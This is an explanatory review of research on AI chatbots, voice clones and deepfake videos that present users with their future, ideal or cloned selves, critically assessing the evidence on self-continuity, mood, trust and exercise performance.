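# AI versions of the user: how future-self, ideal-self and look-alike chatbots affect self-perception, trust and engagement

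## What is an AI version of the user, and why might resemblance matter?

An AI version of the user is a chatbot, voice, image or animated character that a system presents to a person as being that person. Future You, a chat website, builds one from a questionnaire and a photograph. A 25-year-old types in her name, the people who matter most to her, a low point and a turning point in her life, and the work, money and family she would like to have by 60. She uploads a portrait, and software adds wrinkles and white hair. Then she chats with a bot that has her name and her aged face and says it is 60. If she wrote that she hoped to teach high-school biology in Boston, the bot describes a teaching career there as its own past, including the struggling student who finally passed.

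In *Future You*, Pataranutaporn, Winson and colleagues (2024) offered the site as an alternative to exercises that psychologists already used. One, writing a letter to a future self, depends on how well the writer can imagine that self. Aged portraits and virtual-reality encounters show people their future self, but a portrait cannot answer questions and few people own a headset. A large language model, the text-generating software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can invent a biography for the future self and then discuss it with the user.

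Other teams use similar tools to clone users' voices, put their faces on fitter bodies or imitate how they text. A more loosely related type of assistant shares the user's personality or opinions without being presented as the user. It belongs in a separate category, because people can like and trust someone similar to themselves without seeing that person as themselves.

### Which self, and what carries the likeness

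A future-self agent speaks as the user at a later age. An ideal-self system shows the user as they would like to be, at any age. *Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an ideal-self system for exercise. The researchers filmed volunteers with good form, let each participant choose an ideal body type, and swapped the participant's face onto the volunteer's body. Participants then watched themselves do the movement better than they yet could. An audio version used a clone of the participant's voice to give encouragement suited to their day.

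A self-clone copies how the user currently talks, what she knows and how she comforts people. In *Talking to an AI Mirror*, Shirvani, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected examples of how each participant would support a friend in need. They then instructed a language model to reproduce the participant's tone and word choice and, in one version, her habits of support. An assistant that is only similar to the user may share any of these traits, but it has a separate identity or no identity at all.

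Real systems can combine these categories. The self-clone that Shirvani and colleagues built copies how the user speaks now but takes the persona of her future self. Future You's prompt template describes the older character as successful in the user's chosen career, with the home and daily life she wished for, so her future self is largely her ideal self too. If she leaves the conversation more hopeful, the character's age, its success, or both could be the cause.

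Systems also differ in which of the user's features they copy. Albrecht, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025), in a successor study also called *Future You*, gave the older self a life story drawn from the user's answers and delivered it in one of three ways: as typed text beside an aged portrait, in a clone of the user's voice, or through an animated face that speaks in that voice. A user recognises her own face or voice at once, but needs a few exchanges to notice her own style of speech. She may never notice that an assistant shares her personality or opinions, so it could influence her without her knowing that its makers matched it to her. When a character is presented as the user, she knows that it is meant to resemble her.

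Users may also experience an AI differently from how its designers intended. For example, a team may build a future self that the user experiences as a friendly counsellor. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of 102 papers on human-computer interaction, sorts AI systems by their role toward the self: tools that stay outside it, partners in shared work, "intimate mirrors" that enter a person's private reflection, and representatives that speak for her to other people. Future-self agents and self-clones are mostly mirrors. A clone that answers the user's email is a representative, and it raises different problems because its audience is other people. The review adds a separate scale of proximity, from "separated" to "merged", for how far the AI's contributions enter a person's understanding of herself.

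Believability is how far a user accepts the AI as a convincing version of themselves. It can fail quickly. In Popular Science's *I spoke to a 60-year-old AI version of myself*, a reporter who tried Future You received ten paragraph-length messages before typing anything, recognised their questionnaire answers in them, and stopped finding the bot convincing. An implausible character can evidently still be upsetting, as the same bot then produced a story in which the reporter neglected their mother to finish a book, and the mother died before it came out.

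### Theories that predict an effect

The theory behind Future You starts with the philosopher Derek Parfit, who treated a person as a series of overlapping selves whose connection weakens with the years between them. Hershfield (2011) applies this idea to saving in *Future self-continuity*, arguing that someone whose retired self feels like a stranger has no more reason to save money for that self than to give it to a stranger. Future self-continuity is the connection a person feels between her present and future selves. Hershfield divides it into similarity, vividness (how easily she can picture the later self) and positivity (how much she likes what she pictures). Future You has a feature for each. The aged portrait makes the later self vivid, phrases such as "when I was your age" signal similarity, and a built-in request for the happiest family stories adds positivity. The theory predicts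 that the user will then feel closer to her 60-year-old self and be more willing to wait for larger rewards.

Bixter, McMichael and colleagues (2020), in *A test of a triadic conceptualization of future self-identification*, object to the term "future self-continuity" and prefer "future self-identification". Parfit's continuity runs along the whole chain of a person's selves, while the questionnaires cover only one later self at one date. Someone in chronic pain may also feel entirely continuous with a future self she dreads. The AI studies have kept the older term.

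A more practical dispute is whether similarity helps. Hershfield's account treats feeling similar to the future self as a reason to act for it. *Feeling connected but dissimilar to one’s future self reduces the intention-behavior gap* presents the rival position, that people are more likely to follow through on their intentions when they feel connected to a future self who is different from them. For example, a smoker who wants to quit needs to care about her future self and picture that self as a nonsmoker. On this view, a future-self agent that talks and thinks exactly like its user would be badly designed for anyone who wants to change.

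Possible selves theory, which the psychologists Hazel Markus and Paula Nurius set out in 1986, covers the selves a person might become. Macmillan's *Possible Selves*, a textbook passage, quotes their examples of hoped-for selves (successful, creative, rich or thin) and of a dreaded self who ends up alone. People try to move closer to the selves they hope for and further from the ones they fear. Lee and Oyserman's *Possible Selves Theory* adds that an image of a better self raises optimism, but sustains effort only when the person attaches concrete strategies to it and when it fits the groups she identifies with. The image also works better alongside a feared self in the same domain, such as an unemployed dropout alongside a college graduate. A chatbot that plays the user as a contented 60-year-old biology teacher offers a hoped-for self without concrete strategies. Taken literally, the theory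 predicts that chatting with it will lift the user's spirits but do little for her study habits.

Ideal-self videos rest on a narrower idea, self-efficacy, which is the psychologist Albert Bandura's term for a person's belief that she can carry out a particular task. This belief comes from her own past successes, seeing other people succeed, encouragement, and how she feels at the time. Self-modelling uses the first of these sources by letting her watch herself succeed. Peter Dowrick, a psychologist who developed the method with edited video, used the word "feedforward" for footage of a success that has not happened yet. Face-swapping removes the need for real footage of the learner's better moments, which editing by hand requires. Watching such a video should make the viewer more confident at the task shown and lead her to put more effort into it, but this idea gives no reason to expect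 that she will trust the software more or think differently about old age. He and colleagues add a second route, through identity, in which the video also changes who the viewer feels she is becoming.

The same video could also make her miserable. *The Moral Self-Image Scale* summarises E. Tory Higgins's self-discrepancy theory, in which people compare their actual self (who they think they are) with their ideal self (who they would like to be) and their ought self (who they think they should be). They strive to match these standards and feel negative emotions when they fall short. *The differential roles of shame and guilt* gives Higgins's more specific prediction that a gap between the actual and ideal selves brings sadness, frustration and disappointment, while a gap between the actual and ought selves brings tension, guilt and fear. William James made a related point much earlier. *The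 Possible Selves of Diverse Adolescents* (Oyserman and Fryberg, 2006) recounts his view that self-esteem depends on the ratio between what people aspire to be and what they have attained, so it suffers unless they scale back their aspirations from time to time. An AI that shows users their aspiration in vivid detail, with their own face on it, discourages them from doing so.

Both camps agree that the gap between the user and her ideal version affects her, but they disagree about whether it motivates or discourages her. The answer probably depends largely on whether she thinks she can close the gap. The face-swapping system shows her, in one clip, with better squat form, which she could achieve in a few weeks, and with a body type picked from a menu, which she may never achieve. She can also feel both motivated and dejected on the same afternoon, so an experiment that counts repetitions without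 asking about mood would miss half of what the theories predict.

Self-clones come from a different tradition. In the empty-chair exercise of Gestalt therapy, a client talks to an imagined figure, or to a part of herself, as if it were sitting in the chair. Journaling offers a similar exchange with oneself. Psychologists call the resulting step back from one's own thoughts self-distancing, and they expect it to improve self-awareness and control over emotion. Unlike a chair or a diary, a clone can reply. But self-distancing requires the clone to seem somewhat separate from the user, whereas future self-continuity calls for as little separation as possible. Shirvani and colleagues sensibly ask for a persona that is both familiar and distinct, but leave open how much of each. They also warn that talking with oneself can amplify negative feelings. A faithful copy might therefore be a poor choice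 for a user whose inner voice is already harsh.

The relevant idea for an assistant that resembles its user is similarity-attraction, which holds that the more attitudes two people share, the more they should like each other. The psychologist Donn Byrne studied this in people's reactions to strangers. Applying it to software assumes that people treat computers by the social rules they use with one another, as Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass argued in the 1990s. Bie, Wang and Long (2026), in *From Micro-Cognition to Self-Construction*, accept the general pattern but caution that theories about human relationships may not transfer intact. The caution seems right here, because when a company sets an assistant's opinions to match the customer's, the match is evidence about the company rather than a sign that two people independently hold the same views.

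According to the "uncanny valley" hypothesis, a nearly human figure disturbs people more than an obviously artificial one does, so a closer likeness may not always make a character more likeable. Albrecht and colleagues warn that a realistic avatar with the user's own face may be especially prone to this. *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins* (2025) raises the same concern but acknowledges that realism also helps people accept a character. Shared opinions don't involve a face that could look wrong, so similarity might help an assistant that has the user's opinions even if it makes an animated double less likeable.

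### What researchers measure

Self-perception covers what a person believes and feels about herself, including her self-concept (her beliefs about who she is), her self-efficacy and her future self-continuity. Researchers nearly always measure it by questionnaire, before and after the encounter. Pataranutaporn and colleagues used seven-point scales for self-esteem, optimism, self-reflection and several other traits. The standard measure of future self-continuity uses seven pairs of circles that overlap to increasing degrees, and the respondent picks the pair that best depicts her present and future selves. Two papers on the "future self" may have measured different things. Bixter and colleagues reviewed 71 articles and found that 35 measured positivity, 26 measured similarity or connectedness, and only 12 measured vividness. Of the 26, 20 used a version of the circles.

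Even a single score can combine ratings of different future selves. Pataranutaporn and colleagues asked participants how similar they were to themselves at 60, but asked about vividness and liking for a self only ten years ahead. For a 25-year-old, the combined score averages ratings of the self at 60 and the self at 35, although the bot represented only the self at 60.

Trust is the belief that a system is dependable, and participants usually report it on a rating scale after the conversation. Reliance is acting on the system's advice. Experimenters measure it by having participants answer a question, see the AI's recommendation, and then decide whether to revise their answer. Over-reliance is following advice one should have ignored, so experimenters can detect it only if some of the advice is bad. This method works well for quiz questions but poorly for future selves, because nobody can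 yet score career advice from a chatbot that describes life in the 2060s.

Engagement is the time, attention and feeling a user puts into a system. Shirvani and colleagues note that researchers have no agreed definition but commonly divide it into behavioural, cognitive and emotional parts. Clicks, minutes and frequency of use measure the behavioural part. Questionnaires measure whether the user thinks the approach suits her goals (cognitive) and whether she feels interested, connected and satisfied (emotional). A user can score high on one part and low on another, and a high score on any part is not in itself a benefit. In mental health support, engagement matters mainly because a program can't help people who drop out.

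### The matched stranger

If the 25-year-old feels closer to her future self after the chat, the cause may be seeing her own name and face. It may also be half an hour of writing about her goals, an encouraging conversation, a concrete picture of a teaching career, or the novelty of the experience. Pataranutaporn and colleagues compared Future You with a generic assistant chatbot, the life questionnaire without a chat, and the before-and-after surveys alone. The questionnaire group controls for the effect of writing, and the generic chatbot group for the effect of chatting. But no comparison group hears a personal story from an older person, so the design cannot separate the effect of meeting oneself from the effect of meeting a well-informed, kindly 60-year-old.

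A matched-stranger control can test whether resemblance itself matters, because it keeps the content and personalisation the same and changes only who delivers them. For example, instead of chatting with her future self, the participant chats with a retired biology teacher from Boston who knows her hopes and tells the same story about the struggling student, but has a different name and face. Each kind of system needs its own version of this control.

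| System | Matched stranger |
|---|---|
| Future-self agent | An unrelated 60-year-old with the same life story and the same knowledge of the user |
| Ideal-self video | The same performance with the volunteer's own face left in place |
| Self-clone | A clone of another participant, with the same task and the same instructions |
| Similar assistant | The same assistant with a personality or opinions matched to somebody else |

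This control takes very little extra work for the exercise videos, because the footage exists before anyone swaps a face. It is harder for future selves, because a stranger who has lived the life the user hopes for is already a lot like her. Comparing the future self with that stranger tests whether presenting the chatbot as the user has any effect beyond that of resemblance. Testing whether resemblance itself matters requires a second stranger with a different life, but this also changes the content.

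Even with the control, a participant who has just met "herself at 60" and then has to rate how close she feels to herself at 60 can guess what the experimenters hope to find. Her behaviour some days later is harder to fake than a rating. Experimenters also have to check whether she accepted the character as herself, because if she did not, she was talking to a stranger, just as the control group was.

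## Does talking to an AI future self change how people see themselves?

People who have just chatted with an AI future self report feeling a little closer to the person they will become. The increase is clearly larger than in people who did nothing, and probably larger than in people who only wrote about their future. It is much less certain that the feeling lasts, that it changes what people do, or that the chatbot has to portray the user's own future self to have this effect. Psychologists had already spent more than a decade studying similar questions with aged photographs, with mixed results.

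### Aged photographs and avatars

In 2011, Hershfield and colleagues published a series of experiments in which people saw older versions of themselves. Ganschow, Cornet and colleagues (2021) summarise the results in *Looking Back From the Future*. Participants who met their aged avatar in virtual reality saved more and were more willing to wait for a larger reward. In a later experiment, people who saw an aged image of their own face rated their future self as more similar to them than a control group did, by 1.1 points on a seven-point scale. They also put more of their salary into a hypothetical retirement fund, and their higher similarity ratings statistically accounted for the difference.

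None of the chatbot studies below produced a gain in similarity that large. But the UK's Money and Pensions Service (MaPS) cautions in *Increasing saving with future self computer aged photos* that the samples were very small and that the researchers called their own evidence preliminary. The researchers also conceded that the experience may have worked partly because it was more fun than ordinary pension advice.

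*Saving for retirement* (Robalino, Fishbane and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2018 trial in which a bank in Mexico sent customers text messages asking whether they wanted to add to their retirement savings, with an invitation to look at a photo of how they might look at 60. Pataranutaporn and colleagues cite its finding that customers who saw such images were 16% more likely to contribute than a control group. This is better evidence than choices about a hypothetical fund, because the customers were deciding about their own money. But the 16% is a relative increase, so if ten customers in a thousand would have contributed anyway, the photo would bring in one or two more.

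Seeing an aged version of their own face can also upset people. In *Emotional reactions to the aged future self matter*, Yeung and Chung (2025) showed 203 Hong Kong workers (average age 41) either an aged or a current photo of themselves. Those who saw the aged photo felt more negative about their future selves, which was associated with feeling less close to those selves. The Future You trial recruited only people aged 18 to 30, so it can't show how a 50-year-old would react.

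*A Novel Smartphone-Based Intervention Aimed at Increasing Future Orientation* (Mertens, Siezenga and colleagues, 2023) tested a prototype of an app called FutureU with 176 first-year students in the Netherlands. The app aged a student's selfie by ten years, turned it into a three-dimensional avatar and ran a short daily chat with it for three weeks. A control group set the same kinds of personal goals without the app. After the first week, the app users could picture their future selves slightly more vividly than the control group could (by 0.22 standard deviations). They never came to feel more connected to those selves or more positive about them.

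Their commitment to the goal they had set for the year also fell much further than the control group's, by 0.68 standard deviations. The team suggests that imagining the obstacles made some students doubt their goal, or that thinking about the future made them want a different one. The study measured thirteen outcomes, most of them several times, so the small gain in vividness (p = 0.04) could easily be due to chance.

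The developers of that prototype had written the chat in advance, so every student received the same content whatever she typed. A language model can respond to what each student writes.

### How Future You builds its character

The 25-year-old who hopes to teach biology sees the site's life-story questions one at a time, each with a sample answer in grey. Pataranutaporn and colleagues took the questions about her past from the Life Story Interview, which psychologists use to collect autobiographies.

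An image-editing model called StyleCLIP then ages her portrait within seconds while an animation of warping time plays. She can look at the result for as long as she likes before moving on.

Next the software writes what the team calls a "future memory". It inserts her answers into the prompt template, which also presents the character as ready to give "definitive advice". Her hopes appear in the template as things the character said when younger. The software then adds follow-up questions on each topic and sends them to GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind early versions of ChatGPT, which writes a short memory in reply to each. These memories form a backstory that keeps the character reasonably consistent from one message to the next. The model only elaborates on what she typed, as if things had gone well, so the backstory is not a forecast.

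Before the chat opens, the site tells her she will be talking to a simulation. The window looks like an ordinary messaging app, with the aged portrait as the character's profile picture and her original photo as her own. Hidden prompts make the character speak first. It introduces itself and mentions that her future might turn out differently. It then recounts what became of her dream, tells its happiest family stories and describes the project it has devoted its life to. After that, she can ask whatever she likes. After they have exchanged 16 messages, a button lets her thank her future self and leave, or she can keep chatting.

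### What the first trial found

Pataranutaporn and colleagues publicly registered their plan for the trial in advance. They recruited 400 people online and kept 344 after excluding those who failed attention checks or had technical problems. Of these, 73 chatted with their future selves for 10 to 30 minutes, 76 answered the life-story questions without a chat, 103 talked to a generic assistant, and 92 only filled in the surveys before and after. The table shows the average change in each group, in points on seven-point scales.

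| Measure | Future You | Questionnaire only | Generic chatbot | Surveys only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future self-continuity (overall) | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Similarity | 0.58 | 0.13 | 0.03 | −0.06 |
| Vividness | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Positivity | 0.22 | 0.19 | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Anxiety | −0.68 | −0.04 | −0.12 | 0.21 |
| Feeling overwhelmed | −0.45 | −0.01 | −0.45 | −0.16 |
| Optimism | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
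| Self-esteem | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.10 | −0.03 |
| Self-reflection | −0.04 | 0.08 | 0.02 | −0.03 |
| Insight | 0.03 | −0.07 | 0.04 | −0.07 |

Writing about one's life and hopes, without a chatbot, produced about half of the gain in future self-continuity. Dividing the gap between two groups' changes by the standard deviation of those changes, which measures how much they varied among people in the same group, gives Future You an effect of about 0.8 against the surveys-only group, 0.65 against the generic chatbot and 0.3 against the questionnaire. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. The estimates for Future You are probably a little high, because changes usually vary less from person to person than scores do.

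The comparison with the questionnaire matters most, because both groups had thought hard about their lives and only one had talked to an AI future self, but it is also the least certain. The team reports a p-value of 0.040, just under the usual cut-off of 0.05. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two treatments worked equally well. But an ordinary t-test on the published means, standard deviations and group sizes gives about 0.07, even before correcting for multiple comparisons. The published figures are compatible with a moderate advantage over the questionnaire or with none.

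The evidence for the chatbot is stronger on similarity. Similarity scores rose by 0.58 points after the chat and by 0.13 after the questionnaire, an effect of nearly 0.5. Future You did not reliably beat the questionnaire on vividness or positivity. The results may differ because only the similarity questions asked about the self at 60. They may also differ because the designers had the character point out what it shared with users, then asked users how much they shared with it. Users may have felt closer to their older selves, or they may have repeated what they had just read.

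Even a real rise in similarity might not help a user who wants to change, such as the smoker who hopes to quit.

The paper's title lists reduced anxiety first, and in the abstract the team reports a significant drop "compared to control conditions". Anxiety fell significantly more with Future You than with the questionnaire or the surveys, but the difference from the generic chatbot was only marginally significant (p = 0.059). The generic chatbot reduced the feeling of being overwhelmed by exactly as much as Future You did, and reduced feeling unmotivated by nearly as much (0.58 points against 0.77). Much of the emotional relief may therefore come from chatting with any friendly bot. Positive emotion fell slightly with Future You, by 0.20 points, though not reliably more than in the other groups.

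The four groups did not differ reliably in self-esteem, optimism, self-reflection, insight or how much they considered future consequences. Agency, the sense that one can pursue one's goals, did differ, but it rose most after the generic chatbot. The optimism result is especially informative because possible selves theory predicts that talking to a contented 60-year-old with one's own face should increase optimism. Optimism rose by 0.24 points after Future You and by 0.26 after a conversation with an assistant that had no information about the user's life. People felt differently about their relationship with their older self, but their wider self-concept did not change.

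For anxiety, self-reflection and insight, the paper also reports an analysis of variance (a test for differences among several groups) with 376 degrees of freedom, which doesn't match its sample of 344 participants. With four groups, 344 participants would give 340 degrees of freedom, and 376 would require 380 participants. The team may have run these tests before removing everyone it excluded, but a misprint seems more likely. Recalculating the anxiety test from the published means for 344 people gives an F statistic of about 5.1, close to the reported 5.13, while using 380 people with the same means would give about 5.6. The mismatch probably doesn't affect the findings, but the team should correct it.

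The uneven group sizes could matter more. The two smallest groups were the two that had to write a long account of their lives. This may be chance, or people may have given up or failed checks during the writing. If they did, the Future You group would contain an unusually large share of people who enjoy reflecting on themselves, and comparing it with the generic chatbot and the surveys would make Future You look more effective than it is. The questionnaire group did the same writing and would have lost similar people, which is another reason to give that comparison the most weight.

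### Do a voice and a moving face help?

If meeting oneself is what matters, a more lifelike self might work better. Albrecht and colleagues tested this with 92 adults in the United States, split into four groups of 23. Three groups talked for about seven to ten minutes with an AI version of themselves 30 years older. One group used text, one heard a cloned voice and one saw an animated face. The fourth group talked to a generic assistant with a neutral synthetic voice and a still, neutral face. All four chatbots ran on Anthropic's language model Claude 4.

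After adjusting for starting scores, the team found that future self-continuity was 0.76 points higher with voice than in the control group, 0.74 higher with the avatar and 0.60 higher with text. The three formats did not differ significantly from one another. The team concludes that developers can skip expensive avatars, which may be good advice on cost grounds alone. But the result is weak evidence that the formats work equally well, because a trial with 23 people per group can reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more. The avatar also had lag and badly synchronised lips, so a smoother one might do better.

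Future self-continuity rose in both trials, but the components that improved differed. In the first trial, similarity rose most and was the only component on which Future You beat the questionnaire. In the second, similarity was the only component on which no format beat the control group. Vividness improved in all three formats, and positivity improved with text and voice. The second team asked about the self 30 years ahead throughout, which could explain why vividness did better than in the first trial, but not why similarity did worse. It would be unwise to base a theory on any single component until a larger trial resolves this difference.

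When Albrecht and colleagues compared the groups directly and corrected for the number of tests, they found no reliable effect on hope, anxiety, energy, motivation or any other mood they measured. Their abstract nevertheless says that all three formats also improved "emotional well-being, and motivation compared to control". Scores on a hope questionnaire did rise by 0.33 to 0.37 points within each future-self group, while the control group showed no significant change. But this does not establish a significant difference between the groups, because the control group's scores may also have risen, only less clearly.

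The format seemed to influence what people talked about. In the text condition, 53% of messages were about careers and business. Reflections on life and the future made up 31% of messages with the avatar, 26% with voice and 19% in text. Because these are percentages of messages, a few talkative participants out of 23 could shift them considerably.

People who rated the conversation as more persuasive, realistic or engaging also gained more in continuity, with correlations between 0.32 and 0.39. The team infers that how compelling the interaction feels matters more than its format. But participants gave these ratings after the conversation, and someone who had just felt moved by her future self would naturally call it persuasive. The paper also reports the link between realism and relaxation inconsistently, as positive in the results section and negative in the discussion.

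Albrecht and colleagues also claim that the choice of language model matters more than the choice of format, because Claude 4 scored 40.8% higher than ChatGPT-3.5 in a comparison of four models. That comparison involved no human users. Each model held ten-turn conversations with five simulated participants based on real anonymised profiles, and GPT-4 then graded the transcripts on measures such as anxiety, trust and closeness to the future self. Five profiles are very few, and a language model grader may give high scores to fluent, warm writing whether or not it would affect a real person. The human trial didn't compare models, because every participant talked to Claude 4. A better model may well make a better future self, but showing this would require randomly assigning people to different models.

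### Writing the reply oneself

*Letters from Future Self* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI future self with the writing exercise it would replace. The 36 participants, students and recent graduates in South Korea aged 20 to 27, each described themselves three years ahead and wrote that person a letter. Twelve then imagined being their future self and wrote the reply. Another twelve received a reply of about 200 words from the language model GPT-4o, and the last twelve chatted with a future-self bot for about 15 minutes. The researchers gave both AI versions the participant's profile of their future self, personality scores, values and career progress, and instructed both to be hopeful but realistic.

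All three groups improved. On average, future self-continuity rose from 5.19 to 5.69 on a seven-point scale, and general self-efficacy from 5.08 to 5.52. Participants also had a clearer image of their future and felt less stressed about their careers. The team found no significant differences between the conditions on any of these measures and describes the AI versions as "comparable" to writing one's own reply. But with twelve people per group, the study would probably have missed even a difference of a full standard deviation. The paper compares the groups' average scores across all three surveys, including the one before the exercise. Testing whether one group improved more than another would have been more useful. Because everyone did some version of the exercise, part of the improvement could also come from taking the same survey again.

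People who received the AI letter were the most satisfied, rating it 6.38 out of 7, against 5.88 for those who wrote their own reply and 5.21 for those who chatted. They also felt more absorbed in their imagined future than the chat group did. Some of the people who wrote their own replies struggled to picture a job they had never done, and one worried that the letter was "a rosy fantasy". The AI letter spared its recipients that effort but, on this evidence, did not change their view of themselves any more than writing their own reply would have.

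The interviews suggest that the format affects whether people believe they are hearing from their future self. Recipients of a letter tended to accept it as their own future voice, and one called it "exactly how I would have written it". Another found the resemblance "somewhat scary". People in the chat group more often described the agent as a close friend, a career counsellor or someone similar to themselves. Some asked it for predictions, including one who asked how many years it would take to pass an exam and was told two at most. Future You is also a chat, so many of its users may have felt that they were talking to a well-informed adviser. Most users told Pataranutaporn and colleagues that the conversation felt artificial, though not insincere.

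Postgraduates who tried Future Me, another future-self chatbot built on GPT-3.5, had similar reservations. *Future Me, a Prospection-Based Chatbot to Promote Mental Well-Being in Youth* (Dechant, Lash and colleagues, 2025) reports two exploratory studies, one with a single guided session and one over a week. According to Albrecht and colleagues, 85% of users valued the chatbot's clear goal-setting and lack of judgement, while half found its replies formulaic at stressful moments. The studies examined usability and experience, so they offer little evidence about lasting changes in how users saw themselves.

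### How long the effect lasts

Both Future You trials took their only follow-up measurement immediately after the conversation. Jeon and colleagues measured participants again a week later. By then future self-continuity, or how close people feel to their future selves, had fallen from 5.69 to 5.33, most of the way back to where it started, and self-efficacy no longer differed reliably from its level before the exercise. Participants largely kept their clearer image of the future, firmer career goals and lower career stress.

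*Stimulating Future-Oriented Thinking and Goal-Achievement Through the Future Self Using Virtual Reality* (van Gelder, Tettero and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer test of the revised FutureU app, which still used no generative AI. The researchers randomly assigned 321 first-year students to use the app, use a virtual-reality version or set goals without further help. Both versions lasted three weeks and showed students a self ten years older. In virtual reality, students asked their future self questions, then switched into the older avatar's body and answered them.

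This time the effects were moderate. After three weeks, users of both versions had gained more than the control group in vividness, connectedness and positive feeling, by 0.35 to 0.49 standard deviations. Over the next six months, their advantage in vividness and connectedness shrank by 0.23 to 0.36 standard deviations. The team calls this a partial reversal, but adding the two phases together leaves an advantage of only about 0.1 standard deviations on either measure. The gain in positive feeling lasted better. The team suggests booster sessions, which an app could deliver cheaply if people kept opening it. However, the share of the app group that checked in every day fell from 41% in the first week to 17% in the third.

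Effects on the students' behaviour were harder to find. The virtual-reality group made much better progress on its weekly goals, but a researcher also met its members every week to help set those goals. The app group had no such help and showed no improvement. Three weeks of contact with a future self, in either version, had no effect on monthly goals, self-efficacy, impulsiveness, grades or self-defeating behaviour such as skipping classes. Future You is a single conversation of half an hour at most, so it seems unlikely to do more, although an AI that talks freely might hold people's attention for longer than a scripted app.

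### Would a stranger do as well?

None of these trials of talking future selves included a matched stranger as a control. Albrecht and colleagues acknowledge that their generic chatbot may not have been an ideal baseline, and they recommend controls that match the conversation's format and structure.

If the 25-year-old talked to the retired biology teacher from Boston instead, and her future self-continuity still rose by 0.42 points, the effect would come from hearing a concrete, encouraging account of the life she wants. Developers could then drop the aged portrait and the claim to be her. If it rose by only 0.22 points, as it did after the questionnaire, the effect would depend on the character being presented as her future self. The interviews by Jeon and colleagues give a slight reason to expect the first result, since the chat group tended to see the chatbot as a friend or counsellor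 and still showed no detectable disadvantage in continuity, but twelve people are far too few to rely on.

A test of whether a future self works better than a stranger would have to be much larger than any study so far. If the future self's advantage were 0.3 standard deviations, the same as Future You's advantage over the questionnaire, researchers would need about 175 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it, more than twice as many as chatted with Future You. If a kindly stranger with the right life story already provides part of the benefit, the difference would be smaller and the groups would have to be larger still.

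## Can an idealised version of oneself raise confidence and performance?

Showing people a video of themselves exercising well seems to make them exercise harder, at least on the same day and perhaps for a few weeks. People also tend to feel happier and more confident after meeting an idealised version of themselves, but in one experiment people who only imagined one reported similar gains. The evidence that AI versions raise self-efficacy is weaker than the evidence that they raise effort.

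### Acting like an avatar, and watching one

In 2007, Nick Yee and Jeremy Bailenson gave people avatars in a virtual world and found that an avatar's looks changed its user's behaviour. People with attractive avatars stood closer to a stranger and told the stranger more about themselves, while people with tall avatars bargained harder over money. Yee and Bailenson called this the Proteus effect. *Leveraging AI-Generated Emotional Self-Voice to Nudge People towards their Ideal Selves* (Fang, Chua and colleagues, 2024) cites a later example in which men who were given Albert Einstein's body in virtual reality did better on a cognitive task.

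The effect has held up reasonably well. In 2020, Rabindra Ratan and colleagues pooled 46 experiments and found correlations of 0.22 to 0.26 between an avatar's traits and its user's behaviour or attitudes. This is a small to medium effect, with the avatar accounting for roughly 6% of the variation between people. The true figure may be slightly lower, because researchers are more likely to publish experiments that find an effect.

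The Proteus effect does not require the avatar to resemble the user, and the Einstein experiment depended on the two being different. Jesse Fox and Bailenson studied something closer to an AI ideal self in 2009. In one experiment, people saw an avatar with their own face lose weight while they exercised and gain it while they stood still. They then did more voluntary exercise than people whose avatar never changed. In another, people watched an avatar of themselves running on a treadmill, an avatar of a stranger running, or an avatar of themselves standing around. A day later, those who had watched themselves run reported the most exercise.

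That experiment included a stranger, so it could separate the effect of seeing oneself run from the effect of seeing anyone run. However, participants reported their own exercise, and some may have guessed what the researchers hoped to hear. The meta-analysis doesn't settle the question either, because it mainly covers avatars that people controlled rather than doubles they watched.

### Putting the user's face on a better performer

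Fox and Bailenson had to build a digital double of each participant, and traditional self-modelling takes a lot of filming and editing. *FakeForward* (Clarke, Xu and colleagues, 2023) replaced this work with a deepfake that put the learner's face on somebody better at the task.

The University of Bath's *deepfake shows its positive face* describes a test of exercise tutorials in which the participant's face replaced the model's. Participants tried planks, squats, wall squats, sit-ups, squat jumps and press-ups, each once after watching a tutorial with the model's own face and once after watching it with theirs. The model looked like the participant and was better at the exercise, but not so much better that the participant could never catch up. The researchers counted repetitions or timed how long people could hold a position. On all six exercises, people did better after watching "themselves",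 whichever video they had seen first.

Comparing the participant's own face with a matched stranger's provides a control that the trials of future-self chatbots lacked. The same people watched both kinds of video, so differences in fitness between groups cannot explain the result, and practice or tiredness would have made the results depend on which video came first. But participants knew which video showed their own face, and may have tried harder because they could tell that the researchers were excited about it.

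The extra repetitions also reflect effort more than ability, since participants would not have become stronger between two videos. Christof Lutteroth, one of the researchers, said that people "can immediately get better at a task", but it would be more accurate to say that they immediately used more of the strength they already had.

In a second experiment, the team put users' faces on a proficient public speaker, and the users' confidence and perceived competence both grew. The university describes this as a boost to people's "skills as a public speaker", but in their abstract Clarke and colleagues claim only those two gains.

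### A month of exercise videos

He and colleagues rebuilt this method with newer face-swapping software to test whether the boost lasts with daily use. In their first experiment, which lasted a week, nine people watched a clip of their idealised selves before each exercise. Ten others heard a motivational message in a clone of their own voice, and a control group of nine heard neutral spoken instructions. Every day, all 28 held a wall-sit (back against the wall, knees at a right angle) for as long as they could, rested for two minutes and then did crunches until they had to stop.

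The team expressed each result as a percentage change from that person's first day, so going from 40 crunches to 50 is a 25% gain. It then fitted a curve to each group's results and compared the curves late in the week. Through practice alone, the control group improved by about 7 percentage points a day on crunches and 13 on wall-sits. The video group finished 62 points ahead of the control group on crunches (p = 0.004). Its lead of 31 points on wall-sits could easily have been chance (p = 0.23).

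The cloned voice gave no reliable benefit. People who heard it ended the week 24 points ahead of the control group on crunches and 47 points behind on wall-sits, but neither difference was significant. The estimates were so imprecise that a lead on wall-sits would have needed to reach about 70 points to be significant in the team's test. The comparison with video was also uneven, because the audio group heard one message before the whole session, while the video group watched a clip before each exercise that also demonstrated the movement.

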